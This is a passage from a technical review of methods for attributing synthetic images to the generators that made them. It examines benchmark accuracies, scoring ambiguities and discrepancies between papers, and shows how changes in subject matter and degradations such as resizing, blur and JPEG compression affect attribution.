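Ratios of between-generator to within-generator squared distance are comparable only if they come from equal numbers of images. Suppose two generators have feature means of 0 and 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. The squared distance between them is 9. If the two halves of each generator's images differ in mean by 0.3, the squared distance between halves is 0.09 and the ratio is 100. With four times as many images, the gap between halves would typically shrink to about 0.15. The ratio would then rise to about 400, although the generators would be no easier to tell apart.

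A higher ratio doesn't always mean higher accuracy. On GM-CelebA, ManiFPT's SL variant has a ratio of 168.0 and an accuracy of 73.6%, while its SSL variant has a ratio of 125.9 and an accuracy of 74.7%. A few generators that lie far from all the others can raise the average distance without making the difficult pairs easier to tell apart.

Song and colleagues also checked which design choices the fingerprints reflect. They clustered the artifacts from GM-CHQ and used normalised mutual information to compare the clusters with groupings of the generators by, for example, type of upsampling. The score is 1 if two groupings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. Averaged over the four variants, it was highest for upsampling (0.643) and the loss function (0.611). Three of the other printed averages don't match their columns. Recomputed, they are 0.571 for downsampling, 0.532 for normalisation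 and 0.412 for skip connections, so the top two stay the same.

Agreement with upsampling is encouraging, because retraining a generator on new photographs doesn't change how it upsamples. It also fits the earlier evidence that upsampling layers leave traces. But only SSL agrees most with upsampling. RGB agrees most with normalisation, FREQ with downsampling and SL with the loss. The loss grouping is also hard to interpret, because its three types correspond to VAEs, GANs and diffusion models, so it can't separate the effect of the loss from the other differences between these kinds of generator.

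### Scores within and across datasets

The first table gives accuracy (%) when the training and test images come from the same generators. The ManiFPT figures are from Song and colleagues, and those for the two Riemannian versions are from Song and Itti. The first four rows show earlier methods.

| Method | GM-CIFAR10 | GM-CelebA | GM-CHQ | GM-FFHQ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour histogram | 40.2 | 62.6 | 57.4 | 50.8 | 52.8 |
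| Frequency curve | 57.3 | 62.2 | 59.1 | 60.9 | 59.9 |
| CNNDetect | 62.2 | 62.2 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 62.0 |
| Yu and colleagues' network | 62.0 | 60.6 | 61.1 | 60.5 | 61.1 |
| ManiFPT, RGB | 69.5 | 70.5 | 63.7 | 65.3 | 67.2 |
| ManiFPT, FREQ | 70.2 | 72.8 | 64.8 | 66.1 | 68.5 |
| ManiFPT, SL | 72.0 | 73.6 | 62.3 | 63.2 | 67.8 |
| ManiFPT, SSL | 70.2 | 74.7 | 61.9 | 63.8 | 67.6 |
| Riemannian, Euclidean distances | 72.0 | 73.6 | 64.3 | 65.2 | 68.8 |
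| Riemannian, geodesic distances | 78.2 | 74.7 | 65.8 | 67.1 | 71.4 |

Every method did better than random guessing, which would score between 6% and 11%, but these scores are low for a closed-set test. Yu and colleagues' network scored about 99% when Yang and colleagues trained it on four GANs and real photographs, but only 60.5% on GM-FFHQ, which has four more generators.

The second table gives accuracy (%) after training on one benchmark and testing on another:

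| Method | CIFAR-10 → CelebA | CelebA → CIFAR-10 | CelebA-HQ → FFHQ | FFHQ → CelebA-HQ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour histogram | 52.3 | 43.2 | 34.2 | 31.2 | 40.2 |
| Frequency curve | 60.1 | 53.5 | 51.9 | 42.6 | 52.0 |
| CNNDetect | 62.5 | 60.1 | 61.4 | 53.4 | 59.4 |
| Yu and colleagues' network | 60.5 | 60.4 | 55.2 | 50.3 | 56.6 |
| ManiFPT, RGB | 62.7 | 60.2 | 66.3 | 53.2 | 60.6 |
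| ManiFPT, FREQ | 65.8 | 62.1 | 63.5 | 54.3 | 61.4 |
| ManiFPT, SL | 67.7 | 60.3 | 57.6 | 56.9 | 60.6 |
| ManiFPT, SSL | 66.3 | 63.0 | 58.1 | 53.5 | 60.2 |
| Riemannian, Euclidean distances | 68.2 | 62.3 | 63.5 | 56.9 | 62.7 |
| Riemannian, geodesic distances | 67.8 | 65.0 | 67.3 | 54.3 | 63.6 |

The best ManiFPT variant beats the best earlier method by 2.6 to 5.2 points, depending on the transfer. But the best variant may differ between transfers, and an investigator has to choose one before knowing the correct attributions. FREQ is the only variant that beats every earlier method in all four transfers, by 0.9 to 3.3 points. The better of the two Riemannian versions beats the earlier methods by 3.5 to 5.9 points. Geodesic distances do better than Euclidean distances in two transfers and worse in the other two, with an average gain of about one point.

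### Whether subtraction explains the results

In the two tables, ManiFPT's variants lose about 7 points of accuracy on average when the training data change, compared with 2.7 for CNNDetect and 4.5 for Yu and colleagues' network. If subtracting real photographs removed the dependence on training data, ManiFPT should have lost less than the other methods. FREQ leads CNNDetect by 6.5 points within datasets but by only about 2 across them. ManiFPT does better on new datasets mainly because it scores higher within datasets to begin with.

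This comparison is rough, because a method that starts with a higher score can fall further. A direct test would train the same ResNet-50 on the same images without subtracting anything. Neither paper includes this control, so it is unclear how much of ManiFPT's lead comes from subtraction and how much from the choice of classifier and features.

The earlier methods also transfer surprisingly well. Yu and colleagues' network scored 60.5% on the faces in GM-CelebA after training on the animals and vehicles in GM-CIFAR10, and 60.6% after training on GM-CelebA itself. In Yang and colleagues' test, however, the same network's score fell from 98.9% to 38.5% when the GANs it had learned to recognise were retrained on bedrooms instead of faces. The two results are hard to reconcile if both tests measured the same thing.

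### Which answers counted as correct

One possible explanation is that the tests scored answers differently. Yang and colleagues used the same four architectures for training and testing, so every test image had a correct label available. The four GM benchmarks contain different sets of generators. StyleGAN2, for example, is in GM-CIFAR10 but not in GM-CelebA. GM-CelebA also has a DCGAN that GM-CIFAR10 lacks, so a classifier trained on GM-CIFAR10 has no "DCGAN" label to output.

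Suppose every image without an available label counts as an error. If the test benchmark has $G$ generators, of which $m$ also appear in the training benchmark, and all classes are the same size, then even a perfect classifier can score at most

$$\frac{m + 1}{G + 1},$$

where the 1 is the class of real photographs.

| Transfer | Generators in the test | Also in the training benchmark | Highest possible score | Best reported score |
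|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → CelebA | 13 | 7 | 57% | 68.2% |
| CelebA → CIFAR-10 | 12 | 7 | 62% | 65.0% |
| CelebA-HQ → FFHQ | 8 | 8 | 100% | 67.3% |
| FFHQ → CelebA-HQ | 17 | 8 | 50% | 56.9% |

Three of the four best scores are above the limit, so the scoring can't have worked this way. (Song and colleagues count 13 generators in GM-CelebA in their table but 11 in their appendix. Even with 11, the first limit would be no higher than about 58%.) Neither paper describes how it handled unmatched labels or gives a chance accuracy for the transfers.

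At least three other procedures would fit the scores, and a score of 65% would mean something different under each. If the researchers tested only the shared generators, random guessing among all the classifier's labels would be right 6% to 11% of the time, and 65% would be good evidence that architectures leave traces that survive retraining. If they merged the labels into broad kinds such as "GAN" and "VAE", the task would be much easier, since always answering "GAN" would score 44% on GM-FFHQ. If they kept the learned features but trained a new final layer on the second benchmark, the score would measure how reusable the features are. That would also explain why earlier methods' scores drop so little, but it would mean the classifier had been trained on labelled images from the "unseen" generators.

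The transfer from CelebA-HQ to FFHQ avoids most of this ambiguity because all eight test generators have a label. Both datasets also show faces at the same image size, so a change of subject can't explain much of the result. The other transfers are harder to interpret. Between CIFAR-10 and CelebA, both the subject and the generators' weights change. A test of content shift alone would keep the generators fixed.

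### Resolutions, model types and modalities

Song and Itti describe their experiments as covering two resolutions, 64 × 64 and 256 × 256, but each transfer stays within one of them, so the results don't show whether a classifier trained on small images works on large ones. Even the low-resolution pair may not be perfectly matched. CIFAR-10's original photographs are 32 × 32, so either they or the generated images were presumably enlarged, which leaves resampling traces.

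The existing benchmarks would allow a test across resolutions. GM-CelebA and GM-CHQ share five generators: NVAE, VAE-BM, Efficient-VDVAE, DDPM and RVE. CelebA-HQ is a higher-quality version of part of CelebA, so training an attribution method on one benchmark and testing it on the other would change the resolution but keep the photographs similar. However, the two sizes of a network would count as different architectures under Yang and colleagues' definition if they had different numbers of layers.

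The abstract also claims better generalisation to unseen model types and modalities. A test of unseen model types might leave all diffusion models out of training, then test the classifier on them. Song and Itti report no such score. For modalities, they added one text-to-image model to each benchmark: Flux.1-dev, Stable Diffusion 3.5, DALL·E 3 and Openjourney. They describe in the appendix how they prompted these models, using phrases such as "a face of celebrity", but give no separate results for them there or in the main text. Their published tables therefore support only the claim about unseen datasets.

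Adding text-to-image models also breaks the rule that all generators in a benchmark share one training set. Flux's developers didn't train it only on CIFAR-10, so CIFAR-10 photographs are a poor estimate of its data manifold. A classifier might separate Flux from the other generators by style alone.

### Differences between the two papers

Song and Itti compare their method with ManiFPT's RGB and FREQ variants. Six of the accuracies they give for these variants differ from those in the 2024 ManiFPT paper. The published version of that paper has the same six accuracies as its latest preprint, so a later correction to the preprint can't explain the differences.

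| ManiFPT variant and test | 2024 paper | 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| RGB, within GM-FFHQ | 65.3% | 63.3% |
| FREQ, within GM-CHQ | 64.8% | 54.8% |
| FREQ, within GM-FFHQ | 66.1% | 63.8% |
| RGB, CelebA-HQ → FFHQ | 66.3% | 58.1% |
| FREQ, CelebA-HQ → FFHQ | 63.5% | 57.6% |
| FREQ, FFHQ → CelebA-HQ | 54.3% | 53.5% |

The CelebA-HQ → FFHQ transfer has the largest gap and is the easiest to interpret. The three transfer figures in the 2025 column are identical to those the 2024 paper gives for the SL or SSL variant in the same test.

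The 2025 paper leaves out the SL and SSL variants, but on GM-CIFAR10 and GM-CelebA, the Euclidean version of its new method has the same accuracies and Fréchet distance ratios as SL had in the 2024 paper, apart from rounding. On GM-CelebA, the geodesic version matches SSL on both measures. Song and Itti say their within-dataset table combines results from the 2024 paper with their own evaluations, but they don't explain the differences or the matches.

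How much Riemannian geometry appears to improve generalisation depends on which baseline scores are used. In the four transfers, the better Riemannian version gains 2.4, 2.9, 9.2 and 3.4 points over the ManiFPT scores in the 2025 paper, but only 0.5, 2.0, 1.0 and 0.0 over the best variants in the 2024 paper. Rerunning all the variants on one fixed set of images would show which comparison is right.

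### A separate comparison of both methods

Another group has tested ManiFPT and the Riemannian method, but only on generators that also supplied training images. *Causal Fingerprints of AI Generative Models* (2025) uses 10,000 images each from BigGAN, ProGAN, GLIDE and Stable Diffusion, so random guessing would score 25%. ManiFPT scored 64.6%, the Riemannian method 74.5%, a simple colour-based method 84.0% and the paper's own method 98.0%. Colour histograms did worse than both manifold methods in the GM benchmarks.

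The result supports the newer method over the older one, but it provides little evidence of how either would handle new training data. The four generators didn't all learn from the same photographs, so it is unclear which photographs ManiFPT should subtract. Image size may also confound the result. In GenImage, the source of this benchmark, BigGAN, GLIDE and Stable Diffusion output images of three different sizes, so a rule based only on size could score at least 75% unless the researchers removed that cue. The experiment also shows the weakness of the Fréchet distance ratio. Yu and colleagues' network had a ratio of 148 and an accuracy of 64.4%, while the colour-based method had a ratio of 3.4 but was nearly 20 points more accurate.

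## Testing on different subject matter and image collections

In content shift, the training and test images come from the same generators but show different subjects, for example because the prompts changed. Since nobody has retrained the generators, one of the classifier's labels is correct for every test image, so 100% accuracy is possible.

Dayal and colleagues' SDXL classifier lost about ten points on new prompt categories, which were a mild change in content. Other researchers have changed the subject matter entirely or taken the test images from another collection. A new collection usually also differs in compression, resolution and source photographs, so a drop in accuracy has more possible causes.

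### Training on one subject and testing on nine others

Mou and colleagues ran a severe version of this test on ImageAttributionBench, which covers 31 generators and has a class for real photographs. Two of its ten subject classes show human faces (modelled on the CelebA-HQ and FFHQ collections), three show animal faces, three show scenes, and two mix many subjects. They trained each method three times, using only cats, only FFHQ faces or only bedrooms, and each time tested it on the other nine subject classes. Random guessing would score about 3%.

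Across 13 methods, average accuracy fell from 90.4% on the standard test, which uses all ten subjects for training, to 45.6%.

| Method | What it classifies | Standard test | New subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA-Det | Small patches, with contrastive learning | 92.9% | 71.3% |
| PatchForensics | Small patches, which then vote | 93.8% | 69.9% |
| RepMix | Whole image, trained on mixed features | 90.0% | 64.3% |
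| SSP | The patch with the least texture | 89.0% | 61.5% |
| HiFi-Net | Colour and high frequencies at several scales | 96.8% | 56.4% |
| Li, Qian and colleagues' method | Handcrafted filters and CLIP features | 96.6% | 46.4% |
| PatchCraft | Patches sorted by texture | 73.5% | 40.9% |
| Omni-DFA | Whole image and local views | 97.2% | 39.8% |
| GFD | A fingerprint separated from the content | 87.7% | 37.2% |
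| FSD | Whole image | 97.5% | 35.5% |
| DCT-CNN | Frequency spectrum | 75.2% | 29.4% |
| ResNet-50 | Whole image | 89.7% | 22.1% |
| UCF | Forgery traces separated from the content | 95.9% | 18.9% |

A method's score on the standard test barely predicts its score on new subjects. The rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.03, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. FSD came first on the standard test and tenth on new subjects. ResNet-50's 22.1% is about what a rule based only on image size could achieve on these generators. UCF and GFD both try to separate an image's content from its traces, yet UCF came last.

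Three of the top four methods classify small patches, which show little of the subject. SSP is the most informative of these because it uses a pretrained ResNet-50, like the baseline, but gives it only the least textured patch of each image. SSP reached 61.5% accuracy on new subjects, compared with 22.1% for the baseline, although the two also differ in other training details.

*RepMix* (Bui, Yu and Collomosse, 2022), the remaining method in the top four, was designed to make attribution work on unseen subjects. It blends the internal representations of two training images partway through the network, which is trained to predict the proportions of the blend. The two images may differ in subject, generator or both. Blending a cat from one generator with a church from another should make the subject a less useful clue. But in Mou and colleagues' test, all the generated training images show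 one kind of subject, so RepMix can't blend across subjects. Its 64.3% may therefore understate how well it would do with varied training data.

Accuracy also depended on how closely the new subject resembled the training subject. Mou and colleagues measured the similarity of two subjects by converting 100 captions from each into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then comparing the averages. A ResNet-50 trained on cats did relatively well on dogs and wild animals and worse on less similar subjects. The same trend appeared for other methods and training subjects. Subject may not be the only cause, because the cats, dogs and wild animals are all close-ups modelled on one photograph collection, with captions from one template. The trend also suggests that the 45.6% average overstates accuracy on dissimilar subjects, because some of the "new" subjects were close to the training subject.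 The classifiers trained on FFHQ faces, for example, had CelebA-HQ faces among their nine new subjects.

### Less data or new subjects

The two tests differ in more than subject matter. The standard split provides about 16,000 training images per generator, while a single subject provides 1,800 of its 2,000 images for training, about a ninth as many. By default, a network makes 10 passes through the data in the standard test and 15 in the one-subject test, so it processes about 160,000 images per generator in the first and 27,000 in the second. The standard test may also be too easy, because images from the same caption can appear in both its training and test sets.

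The effect of the smaller training set probably varies by method. RPA lost only 2.5 points when Livne and colleagues cut its training set tenfold. Cekinmez, Mitsuhashi and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect in *Guess the Unified Model*, where they trained ConvNeXt, a standard convolutional network, from scratch on whole images from five generators. It scored 36% with 100 training images per generator, 59.8% with 500, 93.9% with 3,000 and 99.9% with 25,000. Several of Mou and colleagues' networks started from pretrained weights, which should reduce their need for data, but some of the methods that fell furthest may still need more images.

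Four training sets, all tested on the same images, would separate the possible causes. Suppose the test images show churches:

| Training images per generator | What changes from the row above |
|---|---|
| 16,000 from all ten subjects | |
| 1,800 from all ten subjects | Less data |
| 1,800 from the nine subjects other than churches | No churches in training |
| 1,800 of cats only | Less variety in training |

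Mou and colleagues' experiments correspond roughly to the first and last rows, so their 45-point drop combines all three changes. Filling in the middle rows would take more training runs but no new images. If most of the drop came between the first two rows, the benchmark would mainly measure how much data each method needs.

### Changing the prompts but not the amount of data

Xu and colleagues did keep the amount of training data constant. Their classifier chose among 12 text-to-image generators and real photographs, so chance accuracy was 7.7%. Half of their prompts were captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. GPT-4 wrote the other half, which were creative or surreal. They trained on images from one kind of prompt and tested on both:

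| Test images | Trained on COCO captions | Trained on GPT-4 prompts | Trained on half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions | 89.0% | 71.1% | 85.8% |
| GPT-4 prompts | 69.2% | 79.4% | 81.1% |

Training on one kind of prompt and testing on the other lowered performance by 18 points on the COCO images and 10 on the GPT-4 images. A smaller training set can't explain either drop. With training on half of each kind, performance fell by only about 3 points on the COCO images and rose by nearly 2 on the GPT-4 images.

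Style probably accounts for some of the loss. Xu and colleagues also trained a classifier only on a numerical summary of each image's style, which records which visual features tend to occur together but not where they are. This classifier scored 92.8%, slightly more than their best classifier trained on ordinary pixels. The summary includes texture, so it may capture part of the fingerprint as well as artistic style. But a classifier that relies on a generator's usual style could easily fail when the prompt is for a surreal painting.

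Cekinmez and colleagues varied the subject more systematically. They used seven unified models, which combine image understanding and image generation in one system, including GPT-Image-1, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and Janus-Pro. Their prompts named single things, such as "camel" or "bowling alley", from ten subject areas. For each area, they trained a classifier on 200 images per model, then tested it on 100 images per model from every area. They also trained classifiers on the same number of images mixed from all ten areas. Averaging their results gives:

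| Training images | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Same area as the test images | 61.6% |
| All ten areas mixed | 46.7% |
| One other area | 40.3% |
| Chance | 14.3% |

With the training size fixed, accuracy fell 21 points when the subject changed. But it fell only 6.4 points between mixed training and training on one other area, which is the closest match to Mou and colleagues' comparison. That is about a fifth of the accuracy above chance, whereas Mou and colleagues' methods lost about half. This difference would be expected if the smaller training set caused part of their drop. The comparison is loose, though, because the generators and networks differ and a classifier that scores only 46.7% has less accuracy to lose.

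The losses were also uneven. A classifier trained on vehicles scored 24.4% on food and drink, while one trained on food and drink scored 39.1% on vehicles. Testing a single pair of subjects can therefore mislead, especially if the test is run in only one direction.

Cekinmez and colleagues conclude that subject matter contributes to attribution but isn't the main signal. They asked a vision-language model which subjects appeared in each image, and found little relationship between subject overlap and accuracy. For example, 99% of the images from the "people" prompts also showed clothing, yet the classifier trained on people scored only 36.9% on clothing. Recognising shared objects is therefore unlikely to explain the transfer. Classifiers may still learn how each model renders a particular subject, which would explain why they did so much better on the area they were trained on.

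A further experiment tested whether a classifier could identify which of five languages an image's prompt was written in, but not whether it could still identify the model when the language changed. With chance at 20%, the classifiers scored 20–22% for BAGEL, Emu3.5, Gemini and GPT-Image-1, but 34% for MMaDA and over 50% for Janus-Pro and Show-o2. Janus-Pro often generated unrelated scenery for Japanese and Turkish prompts, usually a tower or a mountain. For models like this, changing the prompt language also changes the subject of the images. A test of attribution across languages would train a classifier to identify the model on images from English prompts and test it on images from, say, Japanese ones.

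### Mismatched subjects without any training

Content also affects methods that aren't trained on generated images. Li, Bongini and colleagues (2026), in *Representation and Reference Selection in Training-Free Synthetic Image Attribution*, used frozen CLIP features to compare each test image with a few reference images from each of ten generators. They attributed the test image to the generator of the most similar reference image.

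With ten references per generator, accuracy was 85.3% when the references came from the same broad category as the test image, such as buildings or vehicles, and 67.1% when they came at random from all six categories. On images made from COCO captions, accuracy was 93.2% with references of similar content and 75.8% with random ones. These figures are for features from the middle of the network. With features from the final layer, which represent more of an image's meaning and less of its fine detail, accuracy in the six-category test was 29.3% for same-category references and 21.0% for random ones.

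More random references helped, apparently almost entirely because more of them came from the right category. Ten random references include fewer than two from the right category on average, and they did about as well as two matched references (67.1% and 66.5%). Fifty include about eight, and they did about as well as ten matched ones (86.2% and 85.3%). CLIP's features therefore contain information about the generator, but similarity between subjects can easily hide it.

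### Moving to another collection of faces

Many face forgeries start from a real photograph or video and change only the face, so they keep much of the original picture. *Learning Counterfactually Decoupled Attention for Open-World Model Attribution* (2025) argues that this content can dominate the traces of the forgery method. A classifier may then learn to recognise the source collection instead of the forgery method.

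Baxavanakis, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Do DeepFake Attribution Models Generalize?*, tested five networks on known manipulation methods in new datasets. Each network learned to name the manipulations in one dataset, and the researchers then measured how often it gave the right name to the same manipulation in another. These are the averages for the two convolutional networks:

| Manipulation | Same dataset | Other datasets |
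|---|---|---|
| DeepFakes | 98.4% | 18.0% |
| FaceShifter | 98.8% | 21.9% |
| FaceSwap | 96.0% | 0.2% |
| FSGAN | 99.2% | 54.3% |
| Average | 98.1% | 23.6% |

The other three networks did no better on average. Baxavanakis and colleagues suggest that the cause is differences in cameras, lighting, resolution, compression and video quality. This is plausible, but some of the results may have other explanations. The near-zero score for FaceSwap means that the classifiers almost always chose another label, which could happen if the two datasets used different software under the same name. For DeepFakes, the generator itself had changed, because the CelebDF dataset uses an improved version of the method. CelebDF also contains only one manipulation, so a classifier trained on it can only label an image as DeepFakes or real. Such classifiers correctly labelled only 15–36% of the DeepFakes images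 in other datasets and labelled the rest real, so they failed at detection as well as attribution.

The FSGAN results show that transfer is possible. Networks trained on the DFPlatter dataset recognised at least 98% of the FSGAN images in FakeAVCeleb, but networks trained on FakeAVCeleb recognised only 13–39% of those in DFPlatter. Baxavanakis and colleagues credit the quality of the newer DFPlatter images. DFPlatter is also much larger, which may matter as much.

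Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DeepfakeGenome*, found a much smaller loss. Their benchmark covers 100 face-forgery algorithms, including some that generate whole faces. They trained classifiers on 36 algorithms applied to faces from FaceForensics++, a collection of YouTube videos. They then tested them on new images from the same 36 algorithms and collection, and on images from 34 known algorithms applied to faces from Celeb-DF, a collection of celebrity interviews. (A separate retrieval test covers unseen algorithms.)

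| Method | Same collection | Other collection |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, fine-tuned | 91.6% | 83.6% |
| CLIP, fine-tuned | 90.2% | 80.9% |
| RepMix | 89.0% | 76.6% |
| NPR | 87.3% | 76.0% |
| HiFi-Net | 82.6% | 74.2% |
| Yu and colleagues' network | 75.5% | 57.8% |
| DNA-Det | 62.4% | 48.8% |
| Frequency-based classifier | 53.1% | 52.1% |
| Average of all 19 models tested | 84.0% | 72.8% |

An 11-point average loss is modest for a task with more than 30 possible answers, and much smaller than Baxavanakis and colleagues' 75-point loss. One likely reason for the gap is that DeepfakeGenome's two collections differ less in how the forgeries were made. If the same team runs the same software on two sets of faces, most of the processing stays the same, whereas Baxavanakis and colleagues combined datasets from separate teams. Learning 36 algorithms at once may also force a network to find more general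 traces than learning five does.

Most of DeepfakeGenome's images come from existing datasets, and Wang, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the content isn't strictly matched across algorithms. A classifier might therefore identify some algorithms partly by the faces or scenes in their images, which could inflate the figures in both columns.

DNA-Det's poor result is surprising because it came first on ImageAttributionBench's new subjects. It may not suit partly forged images. It is trained to give all patches from one class similar representations, but in a face swap some patches come from the original video and contain no trace of the forgery. The best method for content shift therefore depends on the kind of image as well as the size of the shift.

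### Evidence that fine detail is enough

Livne and colleagues provide the strongest evidence against reliance on subject matter in their experiments on RPA. They filtered DRAGON test images to remove either low frequencies, which carry most of what a viewer recognises, or high frequencies, which carry fine detail. RPA scored 46.1%, more than ten times chance, with the lower half of the frequency range removed, but 13.8% with the upper half removed. A classifier that mainly recognised subjects should have shown the opposite pattern.

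Livne and colleagues got a similar result when they cut each 64-pixel patch into 32-pixel blocks and shuffled them. Accuracy stayed at 98.1% and approached chance only when the blocks were as small as 8 pixels. RPA therefore depends on texture within a few tens of pixels rather than on larger shapes.

The transplant experiment, in which adding a generator's fine detail to other images made RPA name that generator, combined the coarse content of a host image $x_h$ with the fine detail of a donor image $x_d$:

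$$\tilde{x} = \text{LPF}(x_h) + \alpha\,\text{HPF}(x_d).$$

LPF keeps frequencies below 0.25 cycles per pixel, HPF keeps those above, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the transplant. In one example with Stable Diffusion 1.5 as the donor, RPA attributed the result to that model at $\alpha = 1$ for all three kinds of host: a photograph, another generator's image and a flat grey field. The grey field result is especially convincing because the field has no subject. Changing the fine detail changed the attribution, which is causal evidence that accuracy scores alone can't provide.

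These results don't contradict Mou and colleagues', because the two teams' classifiers had different evidence available. Mou and colleagues resized images to 256 × 256, which removed the frequency band used in the transplants from most of them. Their classifiers had to use the remaining evidence, more of which may depend on the subject. The useful frequencies can shift with the training images. A version of RPA trained on compressed, blurred and resized images scored 83.3% without the upper half of the frequency range but only 27.6% without the lower half.

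### Why low-level traces can fail on new subjects

Even a classifier that uses only fine detail could fail on new subjects. Upsampling leaves spurious high frequencies that are a copy of the image's own spectrum, so their strength depends on what the image shows.

Suppose generator A's filter lets through 2% of the copy and generator B's lets through 4%. If cat pictures have a strength of 100 at the relevant frequency, the traces have strengths of 2 and 4, and a classifier can learn to attribute an image to B whenever its trace is above 3. If pictures of plain walls have a strength of only 40, the traces shrink to 0.8 and 1.6, and the classifier attributes every image to A, even though B's trace is still twice as strong as A's. Training on both cats and walls would make the classifier more likely to compare the trace with the rest of the image instead of using a fixed threshold.

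Livne and colleagues' example with Stable Diffusion 1.5 suggests that strength affects RPA's attributions. When they transplanted the same fine detail at low strength, RPA attributed the result to another generator, PixArt-Σ.

The texture of the subject can also interfere. Fur, leaves and brickwork have fine detail, which a classifier may mistake for a generator's trace if it was not trained on similar textures. Small patches hide the shape of a building but still show the texture of its walls. This could be why DNA-Det and PatchForensics still lost more than 20 points on new subjects, although the smaller training set may account for some of the drop.

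A third possibility is that the classifier learned several cues but relies mostly on those that depend on the subject matter. Cekinmez and colleagues randomly shuffled the pixels of every training and test image, which leaves little except the colours, and their classifier still identified the correct model out of five 72.7% of the time. Colour can help identify a model when all the images show bedrooms, but a model's landscapes are unlikely to have the same colours as its bedrooms. Ordinary training does not favour cues that transfer to new subjects over cues that work equally well on the training images.

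DeepfakeGenome tests whether removing recognisable content helps attribution transfer between image collections. Wang, Zhou and colleagues trained a version of CLIP on images whose 14-pixel squares had been shuffled, to force it to use low-level traces. Its accuracy fell 9.7 points between the two face collections, from 87.8% to 78.2%, while ordinary fine-tuned CLIP lost 9.3 points. With 7-pixel squares, the loss grew to 17.7 points. Destroying the layout of the face therefore didn't improve transfer, so at least some of the loss must come from changes in the low-level traces.

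The transplant experiment leaves this question open for RPA. The hosts included unfamiliar photographs, but the donors were DRAGON images of the same 100 object classes that RPA had trained on, so the fine detail came from familiar subjects. Livne and colleagues haven't tested RPA on DRAGON's other 900 classes or on ImageAttributionBench's held-out subjects. The ImageAttributionBench test would be harder, and RPA is well suited to it. With 1,800 cat images from each generator, RPA would have more than twice as many training images as it had on DRAGON, so a large drop probably wouldn't be due to too little data. Keeping the images at native resolution would preserve the fine detail, and using only the 23 generators that output 1024 × 1024 images would remove image size as a cue.

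## Testing on resized, cropped and compressed images

Websites and messaging apps often shrink and compress the images that people upload, and users crop images before reposting them. An attribution method should still identify the generator that made the original image. But these operations alter fine detail, which RPA mostly relied on, and a classifier that is nearly perfect on original files may do much worse on altered copies.

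### What each operation does to a fingerprint

Suppose a generator leaves an alternating pattern on a grey area whose brightness should be 100, so that a row of pixels has the values 101, 99, 101, 99. Halving the width by averaging each pair gives 100, 100, which erases the pattern so that no classifier can recover it. Keeping every other pixel instead gives 101, 101, which turns the pattern into a slight brightening (a simple case of aliasing). Two programs that halve an image can therefore leave different evidence.

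Slower patterns survive better. Averaging neighbouring pixels multiplies the strength of a pattern at frequency $f$ by $\cos(\pi f)$, which is 0 for the alternating pattern ($f = 1/2$), 0.71 at 1/4 and 0.92 at 1/8. Gaussian blur averages over a wider neighbourhood and multiplies the strength by

$$e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2 f^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the width of the blur in pixels. With $\sigma = 1$, 29% of a pattern at 1/4 remains. With $\sigma = 3$, almost nothing remains at 1/4 and about 6% at 1/8.

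JPEG compression divides the strength of each frequency in a block by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number. Decoding multiplies that number by the step size. The steps are generally larger for high frequencies and at low quality settings. With a step of 20, a trace of strength 7 becomes 0.35, which rounds to 0. With a step of 3, it becomes 2.33, which rounds to 2 and is decoded as 6.

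Cropping does not change the pixels it keeps, so it does not directly damage fine detail. But it leaves less of the image to examine and can shift a repeating pattern relative to the image's edge.

### ImageAttributionBench's degraded images

Mou and colleagues took classifiers trained on all ten subjects and tested them on six degraded versions of the test images. The table shows accuracy (%) for eight of their 13 methods. Random guessing would score about 3%.

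| Method | Clean | Mean of the six | Half size | Quarter size | Blur, σ = 3 | Blur, σ = 5 | JPEG 65 | JPEG 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-DFA | 97.2 | 90.0 | 96.4 | 79.0 | 95.6 | 89.0 | 96.1 | 83.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 89.7 | 67.6 | 89.2 | 83.6 | 58.8 | 36.4 | 77.3 | 60.3 |
| RepMix | 90.0 | 66.1 | 89.2 | 80.2 | 37.3 | 19.0 | 89.8 | 81.0 |
| Li and colleagues' method | 96.6 | 48.2 | 89.5 | 65.0 | 47.1 | 11.8 | 40.0 | 36.0 |
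| PatchForensics | 93.8 | 38.4 | 89.2 | 60.2 | 44.2 | 10.2 | 14.6 | 12.2 |
| DNA-Det | 92.9 | 38.0 | 87.2 | 56.4 | 44.7 | 12.1 | 14.8 | 12.9 |
| DCT-CNN | 75.2 | 27.7 | 66.2 | 45.0 | 6.0 | 1.2 | 27.7 | 20.1 |
| PatchCraft | 73.5 | 11.9 | 5.3 | 3.9 | 8.7 | 7.2 | 32.9 | 13.1 |
| Mean of all 13 methods | 90.4 | 47.3 | 80.5 | 59.5 | 42.1 | 19.4 | 45.8 | 36.3 |

Mou and colleagues say Omni-DFA and RepMix did best because of data augmentation and feature mixing. Omni-DFA's lead is large enough to support this explanation, but they don't list its augmentations, so its training may have included some of the test conditions. The evidence for RepMix is weaker. Its performance barely changed under JPEG compression at quality 65 but fell sharply under heavy blur, and a plain ResNet-50 had a slightly higher mean.

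The methods rank very differently here than on new subjects. DNA-Det and PatchForensics came first and second on new subjects, but JPEG compression at quality 65 cut both their scores to about 15%. ResNet-50 scored only 22.1% on new subjects but still scored 83.6% on quarter-size images. This is probably because the patch methods rely on fine traces that carry over between subjects but that compression removes, while ResNet-50 relies more on how each generator usually renders a subject, which is still visible in a small image.

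When both the subject and the processing were new, the 13 methods averaged 24.2%. RepMix did best, at 49.4%. Omni-DFA scored 31.5%, so its resistance to blur and compression helped little with unfamiliar subjects.

Li and colleagues ran a smaller test with eight generators, where chance accuracy is 12.5%. Mild JPEG compression (quality 95) reduced DNA-Det's accuracy from 38.8% to 12.7%, while RepMix lost only a point. Shrinking images to a quarter of their size reduced the accuracy of Li and colleagues' own method from 99.1% to 43.8%. This fits the method's design, since its handcrafted filters pick out detail that shrinking removes.

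### What a test on 256-pixel images measures

Mou and colleagues resized and cropped every image to 256 × 256 pixels, so even the "clean" test images were usually a quarter of their original width and height.

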